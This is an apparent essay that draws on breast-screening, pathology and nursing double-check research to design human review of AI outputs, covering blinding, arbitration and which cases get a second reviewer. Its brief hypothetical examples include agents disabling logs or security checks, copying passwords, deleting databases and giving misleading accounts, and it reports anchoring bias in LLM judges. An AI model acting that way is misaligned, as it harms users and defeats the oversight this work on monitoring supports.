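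Cooper and colleagues describe a later Dutch experiment in which third readers reviewed the disagreements and decided which women they would have recalled. With this simulated arbitration, sensitivity was 76% for blinded and 73% for unblinded reading, so arbitration removed more than half of blinding's advantage in sensitivity. Positive predictive value was now higher with blinding, at 31% against 28%. A team reviewing AI outputs should therefore expect blinding to catch more failures when a flag from either reviewer is enough, and mainly to reduce false flags when a third reviewer settles disagreements.

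A randomised experiment on skin biopsies gives stronger evidence that a first opinion changes the second. Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 149 pathologists to diagnose a set of slides and gave them the same slides again at least a year later. According to the University of Washington, the pathologists did not know they had seen the slides before, and received an earlier physician's diagnosis for only some slides. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that a milder earlier diagnosis made pathologists 38% more likely to lower their own, and a more severe one made them 52% more likely to raise it.

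The earlier report also swayed pathologists who had been right the first time. They were about twice as likely to switch to a more severe, wrong diagnosis if the earlier report was more severe, and 37% more likely to switch to a milder, wrong one if it was milder. Switching to a milder diagnosis is the more worrying error for a team looking for severe failures, because it shows that a competent reviewer can drop a correct flag after seeing a reassuring first opinion. Years of experience did not protect the participants from this influence, and many pathologists say they prefer to see the first report.

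### Seniority and routine

A first opinion may carry more weight when it comes from a more experienced reader. De Vries and colleagues studied 83,265 examinations in the north-east of Scotland, where 11 readers worked in 81 pairings and the second reader could choose to see the first verdict. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. This agreement was not associated with the recall rate or the number of cancers found.

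The absence of measured harm is only weakly reassuring. The service found 712 cancers, fewer than nine per pairing on average, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference between pairs. The researchers also had no data on interval cancers, and the records did not show which second readers had looked at the first reader's verdict. An inexperienced reader may be right to agree with an experienced one, but the pair then provides less than two independent readings.

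High agreement is a poor measure of quality for the same reason. Reviewers can agree because both are skilled, because one follows the other, or because almost every case is harmless. Quinn and colleagues' readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens, yet both readers cleared 36% of the cancers.

Hospital medication checks show how easily a second check can lose its independence in daily work. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses completed a double check for nearly 94% of these 3,563 doses, but an independent one for only 36 (1.0%). In almost all the other checks, one nurse first told the other something that could influence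 the check, such as the expected dose.

These required checks had no clear association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), although each took more than six minutes. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do a check that the rules did not require. That may be because nurses recognised when a check was worthwhile, or because more careful nurses asked for one.

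With only 36 independent checks, the observers could not test whether independence would have helped. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses detected more errors than one in a simulation. Evidence from real wards is limited. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only 13 studies, and their quality varied widely.

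Nurses' double checks lose their independence for reasons that would apply in any busy review team. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads and not having a second nurse available. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and that each checker may rely on the other to be careful. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* adds that many staff think a double check is mainly for sharing responsibility. A written policy is unlikely to overcome all of these problems. Software that hides the first verdict from the second reviewer has a better chance, because a hurried reviewer cannot skip it.

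### Hiding verdicts in AI review

The closest experiments on AI review tested how a model's suggestion, rather than a colleague's verdict, influences reviewers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that people labelling text readily adopted labels suggested by a language model, and that the model then scored better when evaluated against those people's labels. An evaluation team risks the same circularity if it shows reviewers a model's score before they judge a transcript. A first human verdict would probably also sway a second reviewer of AI outputs, but this is an inference from mammography and pathology.

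Human checks of an automated judge can give very different results when the reviewers work blind. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which eight annotators labelled cases without seeing the judge's output, and the results differed sharply from those of an earlier check. Blinding was only part of the cause, because the annotators had only brief instructions while the judge had a detailed scoring guide. The annotators' agreement with each other was also barely above chance. Blinding exposes such disagreements, some of which will come from vague instructions that the team can fix.

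Language models that act as reviewers also need blinding. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts, sometimes adding a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score, which was in fact random. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the note was present, and the acceptance rate of one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, fell by 22 percentage points. In a separate test on company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label shifted 10% of the models' correct judgments towards it. Neither telling the models to disregard the note nor asking them to reason step by step reduced the overall shift in scores. Newer models may be less susceptible, but the earlier score is easy to leave out of the prompt.

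For human reviewers, the software should hide the first verdict, the first reviewer's name and comments, and any model score until the second reviewer has saved a verdict, and can then reveal them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, follows this order with model outputs. de Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see a colleague's opinion so that they can learn from it, and showing it after they save their own verdict keeps most of that training value. If a reviewer later changes a verdict, the system should keep the original. It should also record who opened what and when, which the Scottish records did not.

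Tiered queues can reveal the first verdict even when the software hides it. If the second tier receives only cases that the first tier flagged, its reviewers know that someone found each case suspicious. Mixing in some cleared cases, without marking them, makes the queue less informative about the first verdict but adds reading time.

A team can test whether second reviewers copy the first reviewer's verdicts without knowing which cases are true failures. It can alternate between hiding and showing the first verdict, as the Dutch programme did, and measure how often the second reviewer flags cases that the first flagged and cases that the first cleared. A change in the rate for flagged cases suggests copied flags, and a change in the rate for cleared cases suggests copied clear verdicts.

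### Choosing reviewers who miss different things

Blinding does not remove the overlap that comes from hard cases and shared training, so the choice of reviewers may matter more. The Dutch radiographers described earlier, whose training differed from the radiologists', found cancers that the radiologists had missed. In AI review, a security engineer might notice that an agent has disabled a log, and a clinician might notice a dangerous dose in the same transcript. Neither would be much help in catching the other's kind of failure, so a pair like this needs the either rule.

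Random pairing also helps, because two people who always work together come to share habits, and their manager cannot easily tell a weak reviewer from a hard batch of cases. Drawing one reviewer at random from each of two groups with different expertise varies the pairs while keeping both kinds of expertise in each. The order of review should also be random, so that senior staff do not always go first and influence the second reviewer if blinding fails.

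Reviewers can also work from different evidence. One might read an agent's transcript from the beginning, while the other uses the system logs to work out what the agent did before reading the agent's account. If that account is misleading but plausible, two reviewers who start with it may well be misled in the same way. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found something similar with an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its conclusion and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quoted evidence. A tool that gathers material for the second reviewer should therefore leave out its verdict.

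Splitting the evidence may make each reviewer less accurate, but it can still reduce the share of failures that get past both. In the earlier example of easy and hard failures, two similar reviewers each missed 40% of the failures, and 25% got past both. If different evidence raised each reviewer's miss rate to 45% but made the misses independent, only about 20% would get past both.

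## Settling disagreements by discussion or a third reviewer

Two reviewers who work blind may disagree more often than two who can see each other's verdicts, and unless the team escalates every flag, somebody has to decide those cases. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017), in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, collected 26 studies of how breast screening programmes settle disagreements. They found that researchers use "arbitration" and "consensus" interchangeably, so it is safer to ask what each person sees and who makes the final decision.

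### Four procedures

In the simplest procedure, a third reader sees both verdicts, looks at whatever worried one of the first two, and makes the final decision on whether it justifies a recall.

A third reader can also vote without knowing what the first two disagreed about, which Geijer and Geijer call pseudo-arbitration. The result is the same as a majority vote of three readers on every case, because a third vote cannot change a verdict that two readers share. If three independent reviewers each have sensitivity s, the procedure has a sensitivity of 3s² − 2s³. That is 90% for reviewers who each catch 80% of failures, but only 43% for reviewers who each catch 45%, slightly worse than one reviewer alone.

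In Norway the two radiologists discuss the case and consult a third only if they cannot agree. The share of disagreements that discussion settles varies widely. According to Hackney and colleagues' tables, the two readers settled 2,508 of 2,556 disagreements in the Spanish programme that Posso and colleagues studied, but only 149 of 332 in a Dutch study.

The other 183 Dutch cases went to a panel of three radiologists who had not read them before. Each voted without seeing the others' votes, and one vote for referral was enough to refer the woman. Irish panels have three to five members, often including one of the original readers, who discuss the case together. In an early Irish study, any one member could still insist on a recall after the discussion. A panel needs its own rule for combining votes, and the Dutch panel and those in the early Irish study both used the either rule.

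None of these procedures can catch a cancer that both readers missed, because nobody sends that case to the arbitrator. According to Public Health England's *NHS Breast Screening Programme Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), the arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading but can increase specificity". This is relative to recalling every woman whom either reader flagged. Danish consensus did better than each reader working alone, but only because two people had already looked for cancers. The consensus meeting could only keep or discard their correct flags.

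To catch cases that all the readers missed, a programme needs another source of flags. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed a case again if the initial readers had decided against recall but an AI tool had flagged it.

### What arbitration saves and what it loses

In the Dutch experiment with simulated arbitration, doctors had already examined every woman on whom the first two readers disagreed, including those the third readers would have cleared, so the researchers could count the cancers arbitration would have missed. Hackney and colleagues report that in the blinded months, arbitration would have cut recalls from 3.4% to 2.2% of women and lowered sensitivity by about seven percentage points. It would have avoided about 17 recalls for each cancer missed. In the unblinded months, sensitivity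 would have fallen by about three points, which could be chance.

In a second analysis of the same screens, the third reader ruled only on inconclusive flags, where a radiologist had wanted more images before judging. Firmer flags still led to recall. With blinded reading, the recall rate fell to 2.8% and sensitivity fell by two points, a drop that could be due to chance. The programme would have avoided roughly 30 recalls for each additional cancer missed. Arbitration seems to do less harm when it covers only inconclusive flags. However, the third readers knew that their decisions would not affect anyone, and real arbitrators might be more cautious.

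Norway's rules make a similar distinction. In the early years of the programme, a meeting could not dismiss a score of 3 or more out of 5 unless the reader who gave it agreed. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 of the programme's screenings. The readers disagreed on 54,447, and the meetings dismissed two thirds of these. The remaining third included 1,326 cancers, almost a quarter of all those the programme detected. The meetings also dismissed some cases that both readers had flagged. Among all 40,312 dismissals, 117 women had an interval cancer, 6.5% of the programme's interval cancers.

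The table shows how many flags from a single reader an arbitrator or meeting dismissed for each cancer among those dismissed. This ratio varies widely between programmes. The Shrewsbury figures come from *Does arbitration work?* (Williams, Deane and colleagues, 2021), and the later Norwegian ones from *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022). The others are from Hackney and colleagues.

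| Programme | Who decided | Flags dismissed | Cancers among them | Dismissals per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, blinded months | Third reader | 12 per 1,000 women | 0.7 per 1,000 women | 17 |
| Netherlands, 1998–2001 | Panel of three | 94 | 3 | 31 |
| Shrewsbury, 2015–2017 | Arbitration | 829 | 11 | 75 |
| Norway, 2006–2017 | Discussion | 27,008 | 340 | 79 |
| Italy, 2000–2004 | Third reader | 311 | 2 | 156 |
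| Italy, 2009–2010 | Third reader | 216 | 1 | 216 |

These counts are not strictly comparable. The Shrewsbury audit includes only cancers in the same breast at the next screen, the Norwegian figure includes any breast cancer within about two years, and the earlier Italian study had follow-up for fewer than half of the women whose flags were dismissed. But most of the variation probably comes from how readily the first readers flag women. In the later Italian study, the two readers together flagged 6.8% of women, twice the Dutch rate. When reviewers flag sparingly, each flag is more likely to be right, and dismissing it is more likely to be a mistake. A team whose reviewers flag sparingly should therefore be slower to let an arbitrator overrule them.

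The table is no guide to whether a panel is better than a single arbitrator. Hackney and colleagues found no study that compared the accuracy of the two, and no evidence for the common belief that groups miss fewer cancers. Audits of single programmes cannot settle it either:

- In Coventry, where a third reader decides, Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, counted 5,635 arbitrations. They led to the recall of 27% of the women, and 8.4% of those recalled had cancer.
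- In Northern Ireland, Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, audited 815 disagreements that went to a meeting. It recalled 312 women (38%), of whom 40 (13%) had cancer.
- In Dublin, Healy and colleagues studied 187,333 screenings, of which 1.3% went to a panel. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that the panel recalled 40% of those women and that they accounted for 9.4% of all cancers diagnosed.

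The two meetings recalled more women than the Coventry arbitrators and found cancer in a larger share of those they recalled, but the flags they judged came from different readers. None of the three audits gives the number of dismissed women who later had cancer. The Dublin centre kept poor records of interval cancers, and the Northern Irish centre checked only that its overall rate stayed within national limits.

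The evidence for a blind third vote is older and comes from chest X-rays. In a study published in 1978, Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists independently read 100 films, then compared ways of combining the readings. According to Geijer and Geijer, the blind third vote was the most effective. It cut errors by 37%, produced 18% more correct readings and added 19% to the cost of an error-free reading.

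The first two figures imply that a single radiologist misread about a third of the films and that the blind vote reduced this to about a fifth. A method that works on such frequent errors may not work on rare failures, because a majority can easily outvote the one reviewer who notices them. The cost figure will not carry over to AI review either. Two readings take twice as long as one, so the increase was presumably only 19% because the total included expenses that a second reading doesn't change, such as taking the X-ray. Where reviewers' time is almost the whole cost, doubling it for 18% more correct verdicts would raise the cost per correct verdict by about 70%, not counting the third vote.

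### Correct flags that arbitrators dismissed

Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 Norwegian women until their next screen, and their data allow a rough estimate of how many correct flags the meetings dismissed. Of the 27,008 women whom only one reader flagged and the meeting then cleared, 340 (1.3%) were diagnosed with cancer within two years, compared with about 0.5% of women whom both readers cleared. At the lower rate, the dismissed group would have had about 147 cancers, so the flags may have been correct for roughly 190 of the 340.

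Even that estimate is uncertain, because the records do not show whether the later cancer was at the spot that worried the reader, or even in the same breast. Some women may also have breasts that are both more likely to be flagged and more likely to develop cancer. However, a study from the English East Midlands that Hackney and colleagues describe suggests that many dismissed flags were right. Experts who re-examined the earlier images of women with interval cancers classed 10.9% as clear misses if at least one reader had flagged the woman, and 4.1% if nobody had.

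To catch those 190 Norwegian cancers, the programme would have had to recall all 27,008 women, about 140 for each cancer, which would have more than doubled its total recalls. Dismissing most of these flags was defensible, partly because the next screen could still find a missed cancer. It found 243 of the 340 cancers, and the other 97 were interval cancers, which surface between screens. Interval cancers that followed a dismissal, including some that both readers had flagged, had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to the lymph nodes. Cancers found when the meetings recalled a woman on one reader's flag had a median diameter of 11 mm, and 16% had spread to the lymph nodes. Fast-growing tumours are more likely to surface between screens, so delay explains only part of this difference.

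AI review queues often have no equivalent of a patient's next screening. If an arbitrator wrongly clears an agent that has copied a password, that session may never get another review. The Norwegian trade-off is therefore too lenient for severe AI failures.

Arbitrators are most likely to dismiss the flags that are hardest to confirm. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had pairs of readers arbitrate old cases from two London centres. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer over the following three years. In the part of the study with two human first readers, arbitration kept 326 of the 352 cancers that the centres had found at the time. The first readers had also flagged 51 women whose cancers were found only later, and arbitration kept 21 of them.

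The same arbitrators also ruled on flags from an AI tool. They overruled 2,307 of its false flags, but also 93 correct ones. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of those 93 cases, and in 36 of the 84 the tool had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who checked only the marked area would have found nothing. A reviewer of AI outputs can likewise flag the right transcript but cite the wrong passage, for example by objecting to a harmless file deletion in a session where the agent also disabled a security check. The arbitrator should review the whole transcript as well as the cited passage.

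### Seniority and majorities

A reader who correctly flags a case can also be overruled for social reasons. Hackney and colleagues cite research on groups in which one reader dominates the others, or in which people adjust their judgment to what they think colleagues want to hear. In one experiment, a Finnish team skipped discussion so that no reader could overrule another, and combined the separate verdicts by calculation. None of these studies measured how many cancers readers missed because of such pressure. The Norwegian rule that protected higher scores limited the harm, because it let a confident junior reader hold out against a senior colleague, at least until a third person joined them.

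A blind third vote removes the social pressure, but a specialist who recognised a danger can still be outvoted. If only one reviewer in five has the necessary knowledge, a third reviewer drawn at random from a large pool will dismiss the specialist's flag four times in five. An arbitrator who can read the reason for the flag is more likely to uphold it, because people can often follow an explanation of a danger they would not have noticed themselves. But a confident, wrong explanation can also persuade an arbitrator, as the earlier diagnoses did in the experiment with pathologists.

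Whether a third reviewer should see the first two reviewers' reasons depends on why reviewers miss failures. A blind vote works well when they miss failures through inattention, since a fresh reader will usually notice what a tired one overlooked. Seeing the reasons is more useful when a failure takes special knowledge to recognise. A team could get some of the benefits of both by having the third reviewer record a blind verdict, then read the reasons and make the final decision.

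### Who should arbitrate

Public Health England treats arbitration as a different skill from reading, one that depends on making decisions with good specificity. It recommends that arbitrators:

- read more than 5,000 films a year and have more than two years' experience in breast screening, with an alternative route for newly trained consultants;
- take part in the assessment clinics, where they learn what the women they recalled turned out to have;
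- attend the meetings at which specialists discuss screening cases, about twice a month;
- regularly audit their own results and the team's, including interval cancers.

The director of each screening service approves arbitrators individually and reviews their results every year. This guidance rests on expert opinion, and no trial has shown that arbitrators who meet these conditions make better decisions. Its logic is still sound, because arbitrators who never learn how their cases ended cannot know whether they dismiss too many flags or too few.

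The guidance does not require arbitrators to belong to a particular profession. In England they previously had to be doctors, but radiographers can now qualify too. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should send disputed transcripts to someone who still reviews ordinary cases and sees the results of full investigations, rather than to whoever is most senior. For a technical dispute, that person also needs to know the field.

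Arbitrators cannot make up for weak first reviewers without doing much more work. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) compared an experienced team with a less experienced one at a Scottish clinic where most patients had symptoms. The experienced readers disagreed on 0.7% of mammograms and the less experienced readers on 2.5%, yet arbitration led to only four extra cancer diagnoses for the experienced team and three for the less experienced one.

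Arbitration also takes longer than an ordinary reading, and Warren and colleagues assumed it takes about five times as long. At the English first screens, where readers disagreed on 6.4% of women, arbitration would then add about a sixth to the time spent on the two original readings.

### Rules for a queue of AI outputs

The measurements above come from radiology, so applying them to AI review is inference. The main inference is that a single flag for a possible severe failure should lead to a full investigation by default. Arbitrators can then concentrate on weaker flags, where the second Dutch analysis found little loss. For this to work, reviewers have to record how bad the failure would be separately from how sure they are that it happened. An uncertain flag should still be fully investigated if it concerns a catastrophic action, but it can go to an arbitrator if it concerns a rude answer.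 If reviewers start to call everything severe, the team will need to tighten the definition.

If investigators cannot keep up and an arbitrator has to dismiss some of the severe flags, the arbitrator should write a reason for each dismissal that answers the reviewer's concern. The reason should be specific enough for a later auditor to check, such as "The agent deleted a test copy, and the system log shows the original intact." The reviewer who raised the flag should see the reason and be able to object, as Norwegian readers could. If the disputed agent is still running, it should wait or take only actions that someone can undo.

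The team should later give a random sample of dismissed flags to someone who took no part in the decision. In Norway, dismissed cases were more than twice as likely to contain a cancer as those that both readers had cleared, so an auditor would find more failures per case checked. The audit should also include cases that nobody flagged, because about four in five of the cancers that surfaced later were in women whom neither reader had flagged. In Shrewsbury, Williams and colleagues added the cancers that followed a dismissal to the unit's regular review of interval cancers so that readers could learn from them. An AI team can do the same with any severe failure that an arbitrator dismissed.

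A new team can also test its arbitrators before relying on them. For a trial period, it would fully investigate every disputed case while the arbitrators recorded what they would have decided, much as the Dutch third readers did. The team would then know how many investigations arbitration would avoid for each true failure it would miss. If the trial finds only a few true failures, that ratio will be very uncertain, and the team should keep sending severe flags straight to investigation.

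## Deciding which cases get a second reviewer

Breast screening programmes can have two readers check every mammogram because each takes less than a minute to read. Pathologists usually show a colleague only selected cases. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, cite a survey in which US laboratories gave 6.6% of cases a second review before issuing the report. A team whose transcripts take an hour to read will also have to choose which ones get a second reviewer, and pathologists have tested several ways of choosing.

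### Second opinions on skin biopsies

In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2019), Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues compared ten second-opinion strategies on 240 biopsies of pigmented skin growths, which range from ordinary moles to melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each of 187 American pathologists, working alone from one slide per case, sorted 48 of the biopsies into five classes: benign; moderately abnormal; severely abnormal or melanoma in situ (which has not grown below the surface layer); thin invasive melanoma; and thicker invasive melanoma. Three experienced pathologists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy.

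The researchers simulated second opinions by taking every possible set of three pathologists who had judged the same slide, in every order, which gave about 11.6 million combinations. When a strategy called for a second opinion and the first two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the final diagnosis was the one that two of the three pathologists had chosen, or the middle one if all three differed.

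| First verdicts that get a second opinion | All misclassified | Called too severe | Thin melanomas called too mild | Thicker melanomas called too mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 6.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| All | 44.8% | 3.1% | 47.7% | 26.0% |
| Those where the first pathologist wants one | 45.5% | 4.3% | 45.8% | 25.9% |
| Those where the pathologist wants one or the laboratory requires it | 45.3% | 3.5% | 46.8% | 26.4% |
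| Thicker melanoma only | 48.0% | 4.7% | 49.2% | 33.6% |
| Any invasive melanoma | 48.5% | 3.8% | 57.4% | 29.9% |
| Any melanoma, including in situ | 48.5% | 3.7% | 54.4% | 29.7% |

Second opinions on every case reduced misclassification from 47.9% to 44.8%, and second opinions only on request reduced it to 45.5%. Getting them on request therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit, although the pathologists wanted a second opinion on only 43% of slides. The error rates are high partly because the researchers chose many difficult cases.

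The benefit came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. When every case got a second opinion, the share of diagnoses that were too severe fell by half, but the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%. In the two middle classes, most pathologists chose a milder diagnosis than the reference panel did, so further opinions tended to confirm the first one. Even for thicker melanomas, which 72% of first diagnoses classified correctly, second opinions cut the share called too mild only from 28% to 26%. That share would have fallen to 19% if the pathologists had erred independently, but many of them misjudged the same slides.

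### Why reviewing only severe verdicts can backfire

Getting second opinions only on severe first diagnoses brought no overall gain and made under-diagnosis worse. When only diagnoses of invasive melanoma got a second opinion, the share of thin melanomas given too mild a diagnosis rose from 48.1% to 57.4%. The later pathologists could vote down a correct diagnosis of melanoma, but they never saw the melanomas that the first pathologist had diagnosed as something milder.

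The same thing happens in a queue where reviewers only decide whether a case is a severe failure. Suppose each reviewer has sensitivity s, errs independently, and a third reviewer settles disagreements. If only flagged cases get a second opinion, the first reviewer's correct flag is lost whenever both of the others miss the failure, so

sensitivity = s − s(1 − s)².

This is lower than s unless the reviewers are perfect or catch nothing. The table shows an invented example in which 1% of cases are severe failures, and each reviewer catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases.

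| Cases that get a second opinion | Severe failures caught | Harmless cases flagged | Second readings per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Flagged cases only | 77% | 0.5% | 575 |
| Cleared cases only | 93% | 5.2% | 9,425 |
| All cases | 90% | 0.7% | 10,000 |

Giving only flagged cases a second review removes nine in ten false flags for very little work. This makes sense where a false flag would do real damage, such as suspending an innocent user's account. A team that mainly wants to catch severe failures should use its second readings on cleared cases instead, especially under the either rule, where one flag is already enough. Cleared cases make up nearly the whole queue, so the team still has to choose among them.

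Laboratory policies tend to require second opinions more often for severe diagnoses. The pathologists in Piepkorn and colleagues' study reported that their policies would require one for 10.5% of the slides they called benign and 47.8% of those they called thicker melanoma. Raouf Nakhleh, who co-chaired a national guideline on case review, told the medical writer Anne Paxton (2015) that up to 70% of interpretive errors are lesions that the first pathologist missed. In Nakhleh's department at Mayo Clinic Florida, two pathologists therefore look at every initial breast biopsy, including those in which the first pathologist found nothing.

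### Breast biopsies and the value of doubt

Elmore and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of simulation on 240 breast biopsies, with 115 pathologists who each diagnosed 60. The pathologists used four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ and invasive cancer. Second opinions on every case reduced misclassification from 24.7% to 18.1%. Overly severe diagnoses fell from 9.9% to 6.0%, and overly mild ones from 14.8% to 12.1%.

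Second opinions thus removed about a quarter of the errors on breast biopsies, compared with about one in fifteen on skin biopsies. This is probably because most pathologists classified most of the breast biopsies correctly, so a majority vote usually helped. It helped less with atypia, where a single pathologist was wrong 52% of the time and no strategy brought the error rate below 34%.

When second opinions were limited to initial diagnoses of invasive cancer, misclassification fell only to 23.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Pathologists had already classified 96% of the invasive cancers correctly, so few errors remained to correct. Yet about two thirds of US laboratories have second-opinion policies, and most of those policies cover new diagnoses of invasive cancer. Elmore and colleagues note that checking these diagnoses may still be worthwhile because of what the treatment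 involves. When second opinions also covered initial diagnoses of atypia and carcinoma in situ, the share of benign biopsies classified as too severe fell from 12.9% to 6.0%.

The first pathologist's doubt was a good but incomplete guide to which cases needed a second opinion. When cases got a second opinion only if the pathologist wanted one or the laboratory required it, the misclassification rate was 19.2%, close to the rate when every case got one. However, second opinions also reduced errors in cases that the first pathologist had not marked as difficult or borderline.

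Both simulations probably exaggerate how well requests would work in practice, because participants only had to tick a box to ask for a second opinion. They wanted one on 35% of breast verdicts and 43% of skin verdicts, far more than the 6.6% of cases that received a second review in laboratories, though the test cases were harder than usual. A reviewer with a long queue may not want to delay a case or look unsure in front of colleagues.

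Two Norwegian studies looked at CT scans in real practice, where the first radiologist chose which scans a colleague would also read. According to Geijer and Geijer, the second radiologist made clinically important changes to 14% of 1,071 abdominal reports and 9% of 1,023 chest reports. These figures don't measure how many problems remained in the scans that the first radiologist felt sure about.

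### Choosing by type of case

A team can also choose cases by what they contain, before anyone has given a verdict. Stephen Raab and colleagues compared this with random selection at one institution. AHRQ's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how pathologists there spent five years re-examining randomly chosen cases. They then spent a year on consecutive cases from five subspecialties known for difficult diagnoses. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015) gives the counts:

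| Selection | Cases reviewed | All errors | Major errors | Cases reviewed per major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7,444 | 195 (2.6%) | 27 (0.36%) | 276 |
| Focused | 380 | 50 (13.2%) | 12 (3.2%) | 32 |

Focused review found major errors, such as a benign diagnosis that should have been malignant, about nine times as often. The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 12 major errors. The rate ranged from zero in two of the subspecialties to 6% in another, so a reputation for difficulty was not enough to predict where serious errors would occur. Pathologists who know they are reviewing a problem area may also look harder.

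A broader rule for selecting cases can be worth using even if it finds no more errors per case reviewed, because it can cover more of the errors. The College's material also describes work by Renshaw and Gould, who compared selection rules using amended reports, which are reports that a laboratory corrects after issuing them. Reviewing every case where the first diagnosis was inconclusive or suspicious would have covered 4% of cases and 14% of the amended reports. Reviewing all breast, gynaecological and endocrine material, along with cell samples from other sites, would have covered 27% of cases and 88% of the amended reports. The two rules would have caught about the same number of known errors per case reviewed, but the first would have missed 86% of them.

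The 88% is probably too high, since Renshaw and Gould seem to have picked those specimen types because they had the most amendments in the same records. Amended reports also include only errors that somebody noticed. Selecting cases by type can also take a lot of time. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes a laboratory where a second pathologist reviewed every diagnostic biopsy, which came to 55% of all cases.

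The opposite approach is to give every case two readers except the easy ones. Von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues tested this on Danish mammograms. Cancers are easier to see in breasts with little dense tissue, so women with low breast density might need only one reader. Among the 15,587 women in the lowest density group, double reading with consensus found 88 of 113 cancers. The first reader alone would have found 82, a difference that could be due to chance, but the second reader alone would have found 71. At every density level, a single reader would have found a smaller share of the cancers than double reading did.

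The Danish readers also disagreed about which mammograms were easy to read. Each put about 35% of women in the lowest density group, but they agreed on only 28% of women for that group. A fifth of all the cancers were in women whom the programme finally placed there. If an AI team exempts "simple" tasks from a second review, its reviewers may disagree about which tasks are simple, and a task that is easy to review can still go badly wrong.

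### What the pathology guidelines recommend

In its 2015 guideline, the College of American Pathologists recommended that pathologists review selected cases, but it did not specify which ones. In its answers to common questions, the College said that targeted review finds important errors more efficiently than random review, and that reviewing all malignancies may not be the best use of limited time. The College found no consistent evidence for reviewing any particular share of cases.

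Eleven years later, the College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) made two strong recommendations: laboratories should have procedures for reviewing cases, and they should review cases in time to affect the patient's care. It also suggested considering second reviews for organs and diagnoses that a laboratory rarely sees, and using the laboratory's own error records to find others. The second reviewer should be independent and at least as expert as the first.

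The update still lets each laboratory choose which cases get a second review. In *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) list 52 studies, most of them retrospective, in support of the first recommendation and rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate. They did no formal cost analysis. The evidence shows that second reviews find errors, but it does not establish one best way to select cases.

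The advice on timing matters for AI agents because some of their actions can't be undone. A pathologist can correct a report after issuing it, as long as treatment has not begun. A second review the next morning would come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, so irreversible actions need a second review before the agent takes them.

### Specialists as second reviewers

The choice of second reviewer can matter as much as the choice of case. In the 46 radiology studies that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, the rate of significant discrepancies between first and second readings ranged from 0.4% to 22%. At the low end, specialists in brain imaging re-read 1,081 emergency head scans and found four clinically significant errors. At the high end, radiologists at a children's hospital had major disagreements with 22% of 773 reports, mostly on patients referred by other hospitals. Discrepancies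 were generally more common when the second reader was a subspecialist, a radiologist who specializes in one part of the body or one group of patients.

These rates may make the specialists look more accurate than they are, because most studies assumed that the second reader was right. In the children's hospital study, the specialist's reading was the more accurate one in 90% of cases among the some patients with an available final diagnosis. Another study compared second readers within one hospital. Radiologists who worked mainly in abdominal imaging reported major discrepancies in 4.4% of the body scans they checked, compared with 2.0% for colleagues with a secondary role in that division.

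Pathology shows a similar gap between reviews inside and outside the original institution. In the studies behind the College's 2015 guideline, the median rate of major discrepancies was 1.2% for internal reviews and 7.4% for external ones. Referred patients often have unusual diseases, which explains some of the difference. Colleagues in the same laboratory may also share habits and overlook the same things.

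If specialists are available, it may be better to have them review the case first. Piepkorn and colleagues compared general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who have extra training or certification in skin disease:

| First pathologist | Second and third pathologists | Misclassified | Called too mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| General | General | 50.1% | 47.1% |
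| General | Dermatopathologists | 40.7% | 37.4% |
| Dermatopathologist | None | 40.5% | 34.0% |
| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologists | 36.7% | 33.0% |

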